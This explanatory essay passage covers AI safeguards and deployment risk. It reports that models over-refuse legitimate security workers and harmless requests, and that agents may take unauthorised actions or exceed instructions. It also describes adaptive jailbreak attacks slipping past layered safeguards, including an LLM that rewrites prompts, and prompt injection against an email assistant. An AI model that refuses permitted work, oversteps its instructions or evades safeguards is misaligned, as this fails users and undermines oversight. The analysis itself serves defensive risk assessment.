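Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the defences. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set drawn from fields the rules were not designed for, and someone who knew the rules could write harmful actions that matched none of them. The rules and the judge may therefore not remain nearly independent under attack.

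Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. With no safeguard, two runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from this. So the safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the correlation came from how easily the model complied with each request.

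In these tests, most of the layers added very little protection. Without a safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. A separate classifier reduced this to 3%, another safeguard to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. One of those five was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, but blocked none of the harmful requests that the attack had altered. A second attacker, which used a language model to rewrite its prompts, got past the classifier 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the first attacker's search budget.

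Each added layer can also add false alarms, because any one layer can block a legitimate request. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the individual safeguards that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. An operator therefore has to test the combination for both missed attacks and false alarms, and choose layers that do not depend on the same clues. For the email assistant, combining a text filter with a rule about approved recipients probably helps more than combining two text filters, since rewording a message does not change its recipient.

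### Restricting who may use a model

Developers can also limit who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. This restricts scope by user, much as an operational design domain restricts it by road and weather. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two dangers: criminals might use the model for attacks, and the model might take unauthorised actions itself.

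OpenAI therefore released Astra widely but initially limited its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has also restricted the cyber capabilities of its Mythos models. Its Glasswing programme gives vetted users access to capabilities that its public models might block, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

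Access limits are useful because a model's refusals are incomplete. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier missed 10% of requests, and its misses were independent of Astra's, 0.85% of requests would get past both. If the two tended to miss the same requests, as many as 8.5% could. An attacker without access to the unrestricted version has to get past these defences, but an approved user does not.

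But an attacker can steal an approved account, and an approved user can turn out to be malicious. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an access programme that uses identity checks, legal declarations and monitoring, and requires individual users to have hardware security keys. Restricting access also does little about the second danger, since a legitimate user's agent may exceed its instructions. For that, OpenAI relies on training and on monitors that can stop an agent. Restricting access doesn't protect the email assistant from prompt injection either, because the attacker only has to send a message.

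Much of the burden of restrictions falls on legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were often refusing requests from many security workers. OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI tested how often the models at each level would carry out advanced requests, such as finding ways to bypass a login.

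| Model and access | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference because the general model still refused on its own. The test used requests that are among the most sensitive kinds, so it does not measure how often ordinary defensive work gets blocked. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might also interrupt work unrelated to security, especially long agent tasks.

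Vetting also turns away legitimate users. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. If vetting rejects 95% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else, it keeps out 95 attackers and 9,990 legitimate users, or about 105 legitimate users for each attacker. This may be worthwhile if one attacker could use the model to shut down a hospital, but it would be hard to justify if attackers could only use it to write better spam.

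Access limits also lose value as other models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models whose weights anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch.

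A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers in November 2026 and reported that the model had found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, though International Business Times notes that independent verification is limited. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with small budgets. Without such help, vetting would tend to favour large companies that can afford paperwork and staff.

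### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also ties safety duties to scope. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Advertisements count as well as manuals and technical documents, so a provider cannot avoid a duty by stating a narrow purpose in the manual and advertising a broader one.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while an ordinary email assistant is not. A company that adapts the assistant to rank applicants changes its intended purpose and can take on a provider's legal duties. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval laws, so these duties do not apply directly to the road-sign classifier.

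Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These can include backup systems and other protections around the model, so the law does not require a model that never fails.

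Article 15 does not set a maximum attack success rate. The appropriate level of protection depends on the intended purpose, the circumstances and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, and to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If recruiters are likely to let the software reject applicants without checking its scores, a warning in the manual may not be enough.

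These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Deploy, restrict or decline

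Providers and operators therefore largely decide how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately recommend no acceptable level of risk because that level depends so much on how the system is used. For agents, David C suggests estimating the worst case by imagining that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If the operator could tolerate the result, they can deploy the agent and monitor it. Otherwise, they can remove tools or data until the worst case is tolerable, then ask whether the agent is still useful.

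A law firm and a shop can make different decisions about the same email assistant. In this invented example, each receives 200 hostile messages a year and 0.1% of them succeed, so each can expect 0.2 leaks a year. A leak costs the law firm $100,000 and the shop $5,000. An assistant that sends mail by itself saves $10,000 of work a year, and one that only writes drafts saves $7,000. Users of the drafting version miss 2% of the hostile drafts.

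| Option | Law firm: expected loss | Law firm: net benefit | Shop: expected loss | Shop: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends mail itself | $20,000 | −$10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Writes drafts only | $400 | $6,600 | $20 | $6,980 |
| No assistant | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The law firm should restrict the assistant, and the shop can let it send mail. But the attack success rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If a new attack raises it from 0.1% to 1%, the law firm's expected net loss from the unrestricted assistant grows to $190,000, while the drafting version still gives a net benefit of $3,000. The shop also does better with drafts at that rate, because its net benefit from the unrestricted version falls to zero. The drafting version depends on people reading the drafts. If the law firm's staff send half of the hostile drafts, the expected loss is $10,000 even at the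 original 0.1% rate, and the firm is better off without an assistant.

Expected losses also don't show who suffers the harm. The law firm's clients may lose more from a leak than the firm does, and they had no say in the decision. A loss that would close the firm deserves more weight than its average cost alone would give it.

David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. One reply is that this rules out many of the most valuable uses, and that restricting a system enough to make it safe can remove the reason for using a model. CaMeL, for example, completed almost none of the open-ended tasks in one benchmark. An assistant that is not allowed to read messages from strangers is little help to someone whose job is to answer them.

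This objection is strongest for work that depends on unpredictable text. Many other tasks need only part of what an agent can do, and an ordinary program may be enough for some. If the assistant's only remaining job is to copy attachments from five known suppliers into a folder, a mail rule can do that without a language model.

Declining to use a model has risks too, because somebody or something else has to do the work. People also fall for fraudulent emails, and human drivers crash more often than Waymo's cars on the streets where Waymo has measured. The operator should compare the restricted system with the realistic alternative, including that alternative's failures.

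The decision can also change as evidence accumulates. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still opposed keeping powerful models "to a chosen few". Less than a month later, OpenAI judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient for a general release with restricted cyber capabilities. An operator who builds on such a model must judge the risk separately, because the developer does not know which files and accounts the operator will connect to it.
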